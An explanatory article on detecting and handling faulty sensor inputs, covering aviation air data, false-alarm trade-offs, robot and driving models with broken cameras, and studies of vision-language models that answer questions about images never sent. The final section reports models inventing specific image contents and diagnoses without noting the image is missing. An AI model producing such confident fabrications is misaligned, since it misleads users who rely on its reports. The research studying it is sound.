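Analytical redundancy is the use of a calculation from other measurements in place of an additional sensor. In aviation, for example, software can produce synthetic air data, which are estimates of values such as airspeed or angle of attack. It calculates them from quantities such as the aircraft's motion and position, without using the sensors that normally measure them.

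In straight flight with level wings and no wind, the calculation for the angle of attack is simple:

angle of attack = pitch angle − climb angle, where sin(climb angle) = vertical speed / speed

Suppose an aircraft's nose points 5 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft climbs at 8 metres per second while flying at 230 metres per second. The climb angle is about 2 degrees, so the estimated angle of attack is about 3 degrees. A vane stuck at 15 degrees would be wrong by about 12, and comparing it with the estimate would reveal the error even if a second vane had stuck at the same angle. The estimate also has errors, mainly because of wind. A vertical gust of 4 metres per second changes the true angle of attack by about 1 degree before the aircraft responds, so the allowed difference between the vane and the estimate has to be large enough to tolerate gusts.

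*Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) uses such a model because comparing three sensors works only if no more than one is faulty. The model's inputs are ground speed, pitch angle, the rate at which pitch changes, accelerations and altitude. It leaves out the other air data because they are assumed to be unreliable once a vane or an airspeed sensor has failed. Wind is still hard to separate from faults. In the case the paper considers, a filter that ignored every effect of wind would lose all sensitivity to faults. Raising the alarm threshold instead keeps some sensitivity, but small faults go undetected.

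When two of three sensors fail at once, a vote can reject the only correct reading, as happened on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016) describes eight test scenarios for this situation. Each combines a manoeuvre and wind with simultaneous faults in two of the three sensors for angle of attack or airspeed. The faults include stuck values, offsets and runaway readings. A method has to find the faulty sensors quickly, with few false alarms and little computing time.

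The Boeing 787 calculates a synthetic airspeed from its angle of attack, its mass, inertial measurements and the known lift of its wings. In level flight, lift equals weight, which gives the speed V:

V = √(2mg / (ρ × S × C_L))

Here m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration, ρ is the air density, S is the wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack. With invented but realistic values of 200 tonnes, 0.4 kilograms per cubic metre, 360 square metres and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the speed is about 233 metres per second. A 10% error in the mass changes the speed by only about 5%, because of the square root. The calculation doesn't use the probes that iced over on Air France 447, but it does use the angle of attack. A frozen angle-of-attack vane would therefore make the synthetic airspeed wrong too, and the software could no longer use that airspeed to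 check the vane.

### False alarms and delay

Every check with a threshold involves a trade-off. IOOS warns that a limit set too low triggers too many false alarms, while one set too high makes the test ineffective. The same trade-off applies to detectors that learn normal behaviour from past data.

Suppose a sensor sends 10 readings a second, or 36,000 an hour, and a check rejects any normalised residual larger than 3. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of valid readings exceed that limit:

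36,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 97 false alarms an hour

A common remedy is to require several readings in a row to exceed the limit. If the noise in each reading is independent, the chance that five particular readings all exceed the limit is 0.0027⁵, or about 1.4 in 10 trillion. At 10 readings a second, a false alarm would occur about once in 22,000 years.

The remedy also delays real alarms. The table shows the average time to an alarm for constant offsets of different sizes, with size measured in standard deviations of the noise.

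| Offset | Alarm on one exceedance | Alarm on five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 22,000 years |
| 1 standard deviation | 4.4 seconds | About 6 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

The stricter rule detects a large fault about half a second later than the simpler rule. When the offset equals the limit, each reading has an even chance of exceeding it, so five in a row take much longer to appear. The small offset is practically undetectable under the stricter rule. With that offset, the simpler rule raises an alarm every 4.4 seconds instead of the usual 37, but this is of little use because an operator could hardly notice the difference without counting alarms for a while.

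Real noise is often correlated, meaning that successive errors resemble each other. A gust that pushes a vane to one side may affect many readings. In a simple model, the error stays the same for a whole second before it changes. An hour then contains only 3,600 independent errors, and about 10 of them exceed the limit. Each of those lasts for ten readings, so the rule of five in a row produces about 10 false alarms an hour instead of one in 22,000 years.

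With this noise, requiring 15 exceedances in a row would reduce the rate to about one false alarm in 38 hours, because two bad seconds would have to follow each other. But an alarm would then take about 1.5 seconds, and on Qantas flight 72 a false angle could do harm in less than one second. Designers therefore need to measure how long disturbances last in service before they choose the length of the run, because a calculation that assumes exceedances are independent can be wrong by a factor of billions.

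### Faults that leave the residual unchanged

Residual tests rely on the assumption that bad data produce large residuals, as *Cyberattack Detection in Intelligent Grids Using Non-linear Filtering* (2018) points out. A slow drift can violate it. Many systems do not have a fixed prediction but keep a running estimate, which they correct a little after each reading:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (reading − old estimate)

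The difference in brackets is the residual. Suppose a thermostat takes a reading every minute with k = 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The room stays at 20 °C, but the sensor begins to drift upwards by 0.01 degrees a minute. The estimate soon rises at the same rate, which requires a residual of 0.01/0.1, or 0.1 degrees. That is only half a standard deviation. After ten hours, the reading and the estimate are both about 6 degrees too high, but the average residual is still 0.1 degrees. A sudden jump of 6 degrees would have produced a residual of about 30 standard deviations.

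Averaging the residual over a hundred readings would make the persistent 0.1 degrees visible above the noise. But a healthy sensor in a room that was really warming by 0.01 degrees a minute would produce the same average. To tell a faulty sensor from a warming room, the system needs other information, such as a reading from another thermometer or whether the heater is on.

IOOS says that real-time automated checks most likely cannot detect or correct drift. Drift at sea often comes from organisms growing on the sensor, and operators usually don't notice the loss of accuracy until they replace the instrument. WMO, however, recommends calculating the standard deviation of the last hour's readings, and calls this check, combined with the stuck-value test, a very good tool for detecting a blocked sensor or a long-term drift. The check should work well for blocked sensors, because their readings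 vary too little. But a drift of 0.1 degrees a month adds almost nothing to the variation within an hour, so IOOS's view is more convincing for slow drift. Regular calibration against a reference instrument is a better defence against it.

The drift is one example of a more general limit. Suppose a set of unknown quantities x determines a larger set of measurements y:

y = Hx + f

H is a matrix that specifies how each measurement depends on the unknown quantities, and f contains the sensor faults. Noise is left out for simplicity. The software chooses the estimate of x that fits the measurements best, and the residual is whatever the estimate can't explain. Now suppose the faults happen to have the form f = Hc for some set of numbers c. Then

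y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c)

These are exactly the measurements that healthy sensors would send if the true state were x + c. The estimate is therefore wrong by c, but the residual is the same as without a fault, so no threshold can detect the fault. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives this result for the measurements that operators use to estimate the state of an electricity grid.

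Two pipes carrying 10 and 5 litres a second join into one carrying 15, and each of the three has a flow meter. An input check tests whether the first two readings add up to the third. If the first meter reads 12, the first two readings add up to 17 instead of 15, so the check detects a fault, although any one of the three meters could be responsible. If the meter on the joined pipe also reads 2 too high, the check finds nothing, because the readings of 12, 5 and 17 add up.

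A common-mode fault in three thermometers also has this form. If all three measure the same temperature and read 5 degrees too high, their readings are the same as they would be in a room 5 degrees warmer. If only one reads 6 degrees too high and the software averages all three, the estimate rises by 2 degrees and the residuals are 4, −2 and −2. The part of the fault that resembles a warmer room is absorbed into the estimate, and only the rest appears in the residuals.

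An additional sensor helps if it is not affected by whatever makes the others wrong. A fourth thermometer in the shade would disagree with three on a sunlit wall, which would show that something was wrong. But a majority vote would reject the fourth thermometer's reading, even though it is the correct one.

Attackers who falsify data can exploit this limit, because false data that remain physically consistent may pass a residual test. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows this for power grids.

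### What a rejected input should lead to

Detecting a fault and responding to it are separate design problems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore treat recovery actions separately from the guards that monitor the system in their templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. Recovery actions differ greatly in their consequences when the alarm is false.

| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | Danger when the alarm is correct |
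|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Very small at first, but grows as the true value changes | The last value may already be false |
| Substitute an estimate | Some loss of accuracy | The estimate may depend on the same faulty sensor |
| Reduce the function | Loss of that function while the restriction lasts | The system may need the function |
| Hand over to a person | An interruption, and less trust in the next alarm | The person may have too little time or information |
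| Stop | Loss of everything the system was doing | Stopping may itself be dangerous |

The same false-alarm rate can be harmless or unacceptable, depending on how the system responds to an alarm. If the sensor with 97 false alarms an hour holds its last value for one reading each time, it uses slightly old data for about 10 seconds in every hour. Nobody would notice this in a thermostat. A printer that stopped at each alarm would run for an average of 37 seconds between stops and never finish a print.

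Whether a drastic response makes sense also depends on how often the sensor fails. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 hours. With 97 false alarms an hour, only about one alarm in a million is real, so stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile only if an undetected fault did about a million times as much harm as a stop. If the system requires five exceedances in a row, more than 99.9% of alarms are real when the noise is independent, but only about one in 100,000 is real when the noise is correlated as in the example above.

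One option is to respond in stages, with a minor response to the first sign of trouble and a drastic one only after further evidence. The system could hold the last value after one exceedance, switch to an estimate after five, and stop if the disagreement lasts for ten seconds. Weather and ocean services do something similar with their data. Correct readings may fail WMO's rate-of-change test in extreme weather, so WMO marks readings that fail as suspect instead of rejecting them, and leaves the decision to further checks at a data centre. IOOS uses one label for data that are "suspect or of high interest", since an odd reading may be a fault or a discovery. In its *QARTOD Project Plan Update 2022–2026* (2022), the US ocean and weather agency NOAA expects that some cases will always be too difficult to automate and will need a person. Unlike a data service, a controller often has to act before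 anyone can look.

How long a fallback lasts also affects how much harm it does. If a system permanently rejects a sensor after one alarm, it loses that sensor even when the disturbance was brief. In a group of three, this leaves only two sensors, so if one of them fails, the other cannot outvote it. Readmitting the sensor as soon as its readings look normal is also risky, because an intermittent fault can return at any time. A compromise is to readmit the sensor only after it has agreed with the others for much longer than the disagreement that led to its rejection.

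A held or estimated value looks like a measurement, so another program may use it to check a different sensor. WMO therefore advises keeping the original value alongside any corrected one. IOOS uses separate codes for data that have passed its tests, untested data and missing data. The stall warning on Air France 447 did not make this distinction, because it was silent both when it detected no stall and when it lacked valid data to check for one.

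### When declining to answer is worth it

For a system that can decline to answer, Chow's rule gives the level of confidence at which it should do so. The rule comes from the pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs C_e, and declining costs C_r. If the most likely answer is correct with probability p, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p) × C_e. Answering is cheaper than declining as long as this is less than C_r, so the system should answer only if

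p > 1 − C_r / C_e

If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as asking a person, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If asking is half as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 50%, and a system with two possible answers never has a reason to ask, because one answer always has a probability of at least 50%. A reward for correct answers lowers the threshold. The test by Kang and colleagues gives 1 point for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, so the expected score from answering is p − 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is positive only when p is above 80%.

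The same reasoning applies to sensor readings. If the fallback costs C_f whether or not there is a fault, and acting on an invalid input costs C_i more than acting on a valid one, the system should reject a reading when

probability of a fault > C_f / C_i

In the earlier example of a room at about 20 °C, the probability of a fault was 0.7% for a reading of 15, 25% for a reading of 12 and 93% for a reading of 10. If the fallback does a tenth as much harm as acting on an invalid input, the threshold is 10%, so the thermostat should reject 12 and 10 but accept 15. In January, when the fallback might let the pipes freeze, it could do half as much harm. The threshold would then be 50%, and the thermostat should accept 12 as well, even though the sensor and the evidence are the same.

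Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. The overheating detector is 100% confident when it receives a false reading of 850 °C, so under the rule it would never decline, whatever the penalties for errors and for declining. The thermostat's calculation allows for faults, but if a broken sensor sends an ordinary value such as 15, the thermostat accepts it at either threshold and turns on the heater.

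## Experiments with damaged sensor data

Many trained models receive sensor data without any input check, and even a good check lets some false readings through. To measure how false readings affect a model, researchers damage the data on purpose, for instance by blacking out a camera, and compare the results with those on intact data. Recent experiments have done this for self-driving cars and robot arms.

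### Driving models without a camera or lidar

Many self-driving systems combine cameras, which help to recognise objects, with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares ten object detection models that use both. The researchers took recordings from a car with one lidar and six cameras, and removed or restricted the data from one kind of sensor at a time. The table shows four of the models, including their own, MoME. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a model finds more of the objects with fewer false detections.

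| Model | All sensors | No lidar | Lidar limited to 120 degrees | No cameras | Mud on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 65.6 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction scored practically zero, although all six cameras were working. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same recordings. Park and colleagues explain that fusion models like these two mix the data from both sensors before they look for objects, so when one sensor fails, they can't use the other properly either. The training of CMT and MoME included cases with missing sensors.

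Mean average precision does not show whether a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. It uses confidence only to rank detections, so halving every confidence would leave the score unchanged. Park and colleagues also built a version with three decoders, the parts of the network that turn sensor data into detections. One used the cameras, one the lidar and one both. The system took the most confident answer. Even with all sensors working, it scored 33.4, against 70.3 for a single decoder, because a poor detection from one decoder could have a higher confidence than a good one from another. A system therefore can't rely on the most confident answer to find its working sensor.

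Losing cameras usually harms detection less than losing lidar. The model in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) scored 68.3 without its front camera and 65.9 with only the front camera left. Sensors can also be out of sync or misaligned. *MambaFusion* (2025) reports good results when lidar and camera data come from different moments, and *SARFusion* (2026) lists misalignment between sensors among the faults that can severely degrade detection.

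### Robot arms with black and frozen cameras

In the driving tests, the recorded car continues on its route whatever the model detects, but a robot's mistakes change what it has to do next. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulated arm had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The researchers made one camera either send black images or keep sending a single image taken at the start of the task, and left the other camera working. The table gives percentages of 150 attempts for each model and fault.

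| Fault | π0.5 succeeded | GR00T succeeded | π0.5 moved another object | π0.5 pressed on something with over 100 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 44.7 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 7.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 |

The frozen images did more harm than the black ones, and the difference was larger than the success rates alone show. When the wrist camera's image was black, π0.5 usually failed without touching much, but when the image was frozen, it often pushed other objects around and pressed hard for several steps in a row.

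For the first second after the wrist image froze, the models' commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, the two directions were practically unrelated. A frozen image is correct at first, but it keeps showing the arm in its old position as the arm moves, much as the thermostat's stuck sensor kept reading 5 °C.

These models output movements rather than probabilities, so they give no confidence score to compare with their success. The size of the movements is a rough substitute. When the scene camera went black, π0.5's average movement command shrank by about a quarter, but when the camera froze, it shrank by only 7%. The frozen camera was the more dangerous fault, and an operator watching for hesitation would probably have missed it.

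The robot's measurements of its own position helped more when camera images were black than when they were frozen. On a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts when the scene camera's image was black and 5 of 10 when it was frozen. A version trained without the position measurements failed every time. When the wrist camera was faulty, both versions failed every attempt. Two of the nine successes with a black scene image were unsafe because the arm touched something it should not have.

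*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found similar weaknesses in six robot models. In simulation, they succeeded in 92.5% to 98.8% of attempts with all cameras working, 10% to 29% with one camera missing, and 17% to 35% with delayed, frozen or replayed images. On a real robot with a black scene camera, π0.5 and another model, LaWAM, succeeded once in 40 attempts. Suh and colleagues measured a far higher success rate for π0.5 with the same fault, 9 out of 10. The two studies used different robots, tasks and training, so neither result is a general property of the model.

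The length of the task also mattered. When the scene camera lagged by one planning cycle, π0.5 succeeded in picking up and placing an object in 2 of 10 attempts, down from 10 of 10. It still succeeded every time in a simpler task, moving a box sideways.

A camera can also send sharp, current images from the wrong place, for example after someone has knocked it. In simulated tests in *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered π0.5's score by an average of 16 percentage points, while a policy (the program that turns observations into movements) designed for changing camera set-ups lost less than 1. New camera positions are harder to handle in precise work on real robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 5 successes in 30 attempts at a task with headphones and a stand, seen from a new camera position. A training method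 that encourages consistent actions across views raised the number of successes to 14.

### How injected faults differ from real ones

A high score after a fault doesn't always mean that the model handled the fault. In *LIBERO-VPro*, the six models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of attempts when the researchers masked the target object in the images. The object was usually in a familiar place, so a model could reach for that place without seeing the object. When the researchers moved the target and put a different object in its place, even the best model succeeded in only 22% of attempts.

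Injected faults are also simpler than real ones. A test camera typically goes completely black or repeats one image exactly, while a loose connector might alternate between black frames, torn images and old frames. This difference can change the result considerably. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injected camera faults into Apollo, an open-source driving system. Brightening the images, as a standard benchmark does, led to an average of 9.6 safety violations, while a more realistic model of an overexposed camera led to 28.1. For fog and mist, the two approaches gave nearly the same result, so a simple fault is sometimes good enough.

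Researchers who inject a fault know which sensor is wrong and when the error began, whereas on a working robot somebody has to find this out. Because the researchers also choose how often faults occur, their results show how much harm a fault does, but not how often a robot in service would fail.

### Training models to tolerate lost sensors

Sensor dropout adds training examples that have a randomly chosen sensor blanked out but keep the correct answer, so the model has to produce that answer from the remaining data.

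For MoME, Park and colleagues removed the lidar data from a third of the training examples, the camera data from another third and nothing from the rest. On these examples they trained a router, a small network that sends each possible object to the camera decoder, the lidar decoder or the combined one. The router needs no confidence scores from the decoders. Without lidar, it sent 92% of the possible objects to the camera decoder, and without cameras it sent all of them to the lidar decoder. With mud on the cameras, it still sent 81% to the combined decoder, and MoME did only slightly better than CMT. The router probably recognises the total loss of a sensor more easily because that was the only kind of failure in its training examples.

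After dropout training, *MambaFusion* (2026), a different model from its 2025 namesake, kept 85% of its normal detection score without cameras and 67% without lidar. The paper concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but the scores don't establish this, because losing a third of the detection score could be harmless or fatal depending on which objects the model misses.

In robots, too, training on one fault can help with another. Suh and colleagues replaced a camera image with a black frame in 20% of π0.5's training examples. When the scene camera's image was black, success rose from 22% to about 95%. The benefit partly carried over to frozen images, where success rose from 3% to 53% for the scene camera and from 0% to 30% for the wrist camera. But some physical risks increased. When the wrist camera froze, a version without position measurements exceeded its joint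 speed limits less often but touched other things in 10% of steps instead of 6%.

Which sensor the training removes may also matter. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) trained a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. In the test, the robot had a 10% chance of losing all camera data each time it planned its next movements. The table shows successes in 30 attempts, five for each task.

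| Training | Cameras working | Cameras dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 2 |
| Removes the input with the most weight | 15 | 15 |
| Removes an input at random | 4 | Not tested |

The robot has three kinds of input: images, motor currents and the written instruction. The targeted method measures how much weight the network gives to each and removes the dominant one in some of the examples. It also rewards the network for spreading its weight more evenly. The random version lacked this reward, so the comparison doesn't show that random removal alone caused its poor result. Random removal also worked well for the driving models. With working cameras, the targeted method failed all five attempts to close the zipper, while ordinary training succeeded in three. The researchers blanked out the images the same way in training and testing, which makes the test easier than one with an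 unfamiliar fault.

An older approach uses an ensemble, a group of models that a system can combine or choose between. AlShehri and Ramaswamy (2022), in *SECOE*, trained each model for an assumed set of failed sensors by leaving those sensors out of its training data. They report that this preserved accuracy on three datasets. However, with a separate model for each combination of failed sensors, a system with 10 sensors would need 55 extra models to cover every case of one or two failures (10 single failures and 45 pairs), and 1,022 to cover every combination that leaves at least one sensor working. SECOE needs fewer because it uses correlations between sensors.

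AlShehri and Ramaswamy designed SECOE for data streams that stop. A missing stream shows which sensor has failed, but a stuck sensor keeps sending numbers, so the system would need a separate check before it could choose the right member.

Replacing the faulty data needs no retraining but can introduce new errors. Suh and colleagues replaced the faulty camera's data inside the network with an average over normal training images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 23% to 65%, but the model disturbed other objects twice as often. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had suppressed movement, while the network may have processed the average as a real observation. In *LIBERO-VPro*, one model received its own predictions of what the camera would show instead of new images. Its success rate fell from 97% to 54%, and to 22% on long tasks, because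 errors in each predicted image carried over into the next.

### Putting a detector in front of the model

A detector is meant to identify bad inputs before the system acts on them, without changing the model. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. There are several ways to calculate the score.

The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability and treats a low one as a warning. It fails whenever the network is confident about a strange input, as ReLU networks are far from their training data. Other detectors use features, the internal numbers that a network calculates just before its answer. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which in its squared form is

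d² = the smallest value of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) over all classes c

Here z is the list of features for the new input, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. If the averages are 10 and 30 and the standard deviation is 2, an input with a feature value of 16 has a distance of 3.

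Another kind of detector compresses an image into a few numbers, tries to rebuild it, and flags the image if the rebuilding error is above a threshold. The error is usually larger for images unlike the training images. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe how to set the threshold. The designer fits a curve to the errors of normal images and, for a false-alarm rate of 1%, chooses the error that only 1% of normal images should exceed.

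A limit on the false alarm rate can be guaranteed under narrow conditions. The robot failure detector in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes the highest uncertainty score from each of a set of successful runs and uses these scores to set its alarm threshold. With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, for example, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score. A new successful run under the same conditions would then have at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover successful runs under new conditions, such as different lighting, or how many failures the detector catches.

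Papers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal input gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At a threshold that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the median detector produced 26,406 false alarms an hour, even on footage from the same dataset as its training data. At 10 frames a second, that is 73% of all frames. These detectors weren't looking for sensor faults, but false alarms add up in the same way for any detector that tests many inputs an hour.

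*RAPT* (2026), a detector for humanoid robots, therefore also reports how many abnormal runs it catches when only 0.5% of normal runs may trigger an alarm. Its advantage over earlier detectors was larger on this measure than on AUROC. Adding a range check made the result slightly worse, because the strict limits caused extra false alarms.

### Unfamiliar inputs and invalid ones

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not fix the basic problem, which is that a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes both from a dog, so a dog may get a confident label and ordinary-looking features. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis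 distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Choosing only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average in tests with larger networks. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features that worked for one set of images often worked badly for another. Low confidence has a different weakness as a sign of an unfamiliar image, because a normal image may also be ambiguous.

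Sensor faults strengthen the objection. A frozen camera sends a real image of the robot's workplace, which may closely resemble the training data. A detector that examines one image at a time is unlikely to reject it, although it is invalid as a current view. Riccio and Tonella define an input as valid if a human expert can confidently label it, and a frozen image would usually pass that test. Even by their definition, the two automatic validators they studied agreed with human judges only 78% of the time.

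Checks on inputs can also be weaker than the models behind them. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and found that methods for keeping out invalid inputs were "less robust and more ad-hoc than the models themselves". One reason was a lack of examples. A standard dataset for detecting faked voice recordings had 18,000 utterances, while one for recognising speech had over 65,000. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, others further along acted on it. The team still recommended guarding a model with separate defences, because engineers can update these faster than they can retrain the model. Their findings come from experience rather than a measured comparison, and deal mainly with attackers.

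Later work answers only part of this criticism. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a new score, agrees that scores based on a classifier's outputs miss any strange input that gets a confident answer. It also found that how well feature-based scores work depends heavily on the type of network. A designer who can't predict the fault can still control false alarms by modelling normal data. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the false-alarm rate stayed stable when the detector had no description of the coming change, but the average delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps. That test involved changes in traffic behaviour rather than broken sensors.

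A more direct response is to test whether the inputs agree with each other, rather than whether they look familiar. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's joint measurements and recent commands to predict where the gripper should appear in the next image and how far it should move. If the joints move but the image doesn't change, the image is probably old. This is a residual test with a camera as the sensor. In simulated trials with π0, an earlier version of π0.5, it caught every frozen image and stopped the arm safely. When images were delayed, the system tried to correct the error and continue, and the success rate rose from 76% to 86%.

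The test cannot detect a frozen image while the arm is meant to be still, because the image should not change then anyway. Its rules cover the four kinds of disturbance in the experiments, so the results don't show how it would handle others. False alarms do not seem to have ruined many tasks, since the success rate without any disturbance was 93% both with and without the safeguard. That figure would not reflect brief, unnecessary pauses.

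## Experiments with missing images and broken tool results

A missing photograph should be much easier to notice than a frozen camera. Anyone asked to interpret an X-ray that wasn't there would point out that it was missing, even without medical training. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are trained on large amounts of text and can explain that describing an image requires having one. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they act accordingly when an image is missing, and others tested how language models respond when a search engine or database returns a wrong result.

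### Questions about images that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. They sent the questions without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions as if they had seen an image, with no sign of doubt. The researchers call this a mirage, to distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive.

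The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as 98 people. Asked for the type of tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The wording around a question strongly affected the mirage rate. Evaluators often instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. Without an image, the same instruction raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90% and 100%. Models detected the missing image more often in consumer chat applications than through programming interfaces for developers, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed this advantage. The line falsely indicated that there was an attachment, much as a marker had labelled the Lion Air vane's wrong angle as valid.

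GPT-5 graded the answers only on whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a one-word answer would count as a mirage even if it described nothing. The rates measure how often the models failed to flag a problem, which is what matters for input validation, but not how often they invented a detailed scene.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without sending any images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single results, but diseases were more common in total and included heart attacks and skin cancer. The prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a patient who forgets to attach a photograph. They are more relevant to software that adds such wording automatically, because a failed upload would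 then produce almost the same prompt.

The models also did well without images on tests of visual understanding. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. On a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them; random guessing would give 20%. Because the prompt required the model to choose an option, these results are little help in judging whether it noticed that the images were missing. They show that a good score is weak evidence that a model used the image. A small text-only model trained on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark outscored radiologists on that benchmark.

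When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, a cautious one for when it is told to guess and another that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. If so, the common practice of asking a model to guess underestimates how many questions it can answer without the image.

### When the image is present

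A program can detect a missing image by counting attachments before it calls the model, but finding out whether a model ignored an image it received is much harder. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

The researchers asked each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model objected when the image was missing, they labelled that answer "non-mirage-like". They then rephrased the questions slightly and collected cases in which the same image and nearly the same question produced one answer of each kind. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to predict the label.

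On a balanced test, where guessing would be right half the time, simple probes were right in 72% of cases for Ovis and 61% for Qwen. A classifier that read only the text of the answers reached 65% and 52%. Probes given the difference between the internal activations with and without the image reached 92% and 77%, but these scores are less impressive because the labels also came from comparing those two conditions.

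The labels also weaken the result. A model may examine an image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it. An answer counted as non-mirage-like because of what the model did without the image, so the probes may partly detect wording that makes a model object to a missing image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their finding as correlational. The finding makes it plausible that the shortcut also operates when an image is present, but doesn't establish this.

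They also suggest that mirages have two causes. Either the question gives away the answer and the model ignores the image, or the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To separate these causes, the researchers measured how much the question's text changed the probability that Ovis gave to the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For a set of college-level questions, the text typically multiplied this probability by about 3.3. For radiology questions, it multiplied the probability by about 0.7, making the correct answer less likely. Mirage-like answers were still very common on the radiology questions, which suggests that the model was not simply getting the answer from the question's text. To confirm that the model forms a false internal image, researchers would need to alter its internal numbers and see whether the answer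 changed.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The lowest average penalty available to a model that ignores the image is higher than the lowest available to one that uses it, and the difference is

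I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A once the question Q is known, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains when the image V is also known. The difference is the information the image adds. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question, but the answer is yes for 95% of the training images. A model that ignores the image and always gives yes a probability of 95% has an average penalty of only 0.20 (using natural logarithms). If the answers were evenly split, the penalty for ignoring the image would be 0.69. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the question alone nearly determines the answer.

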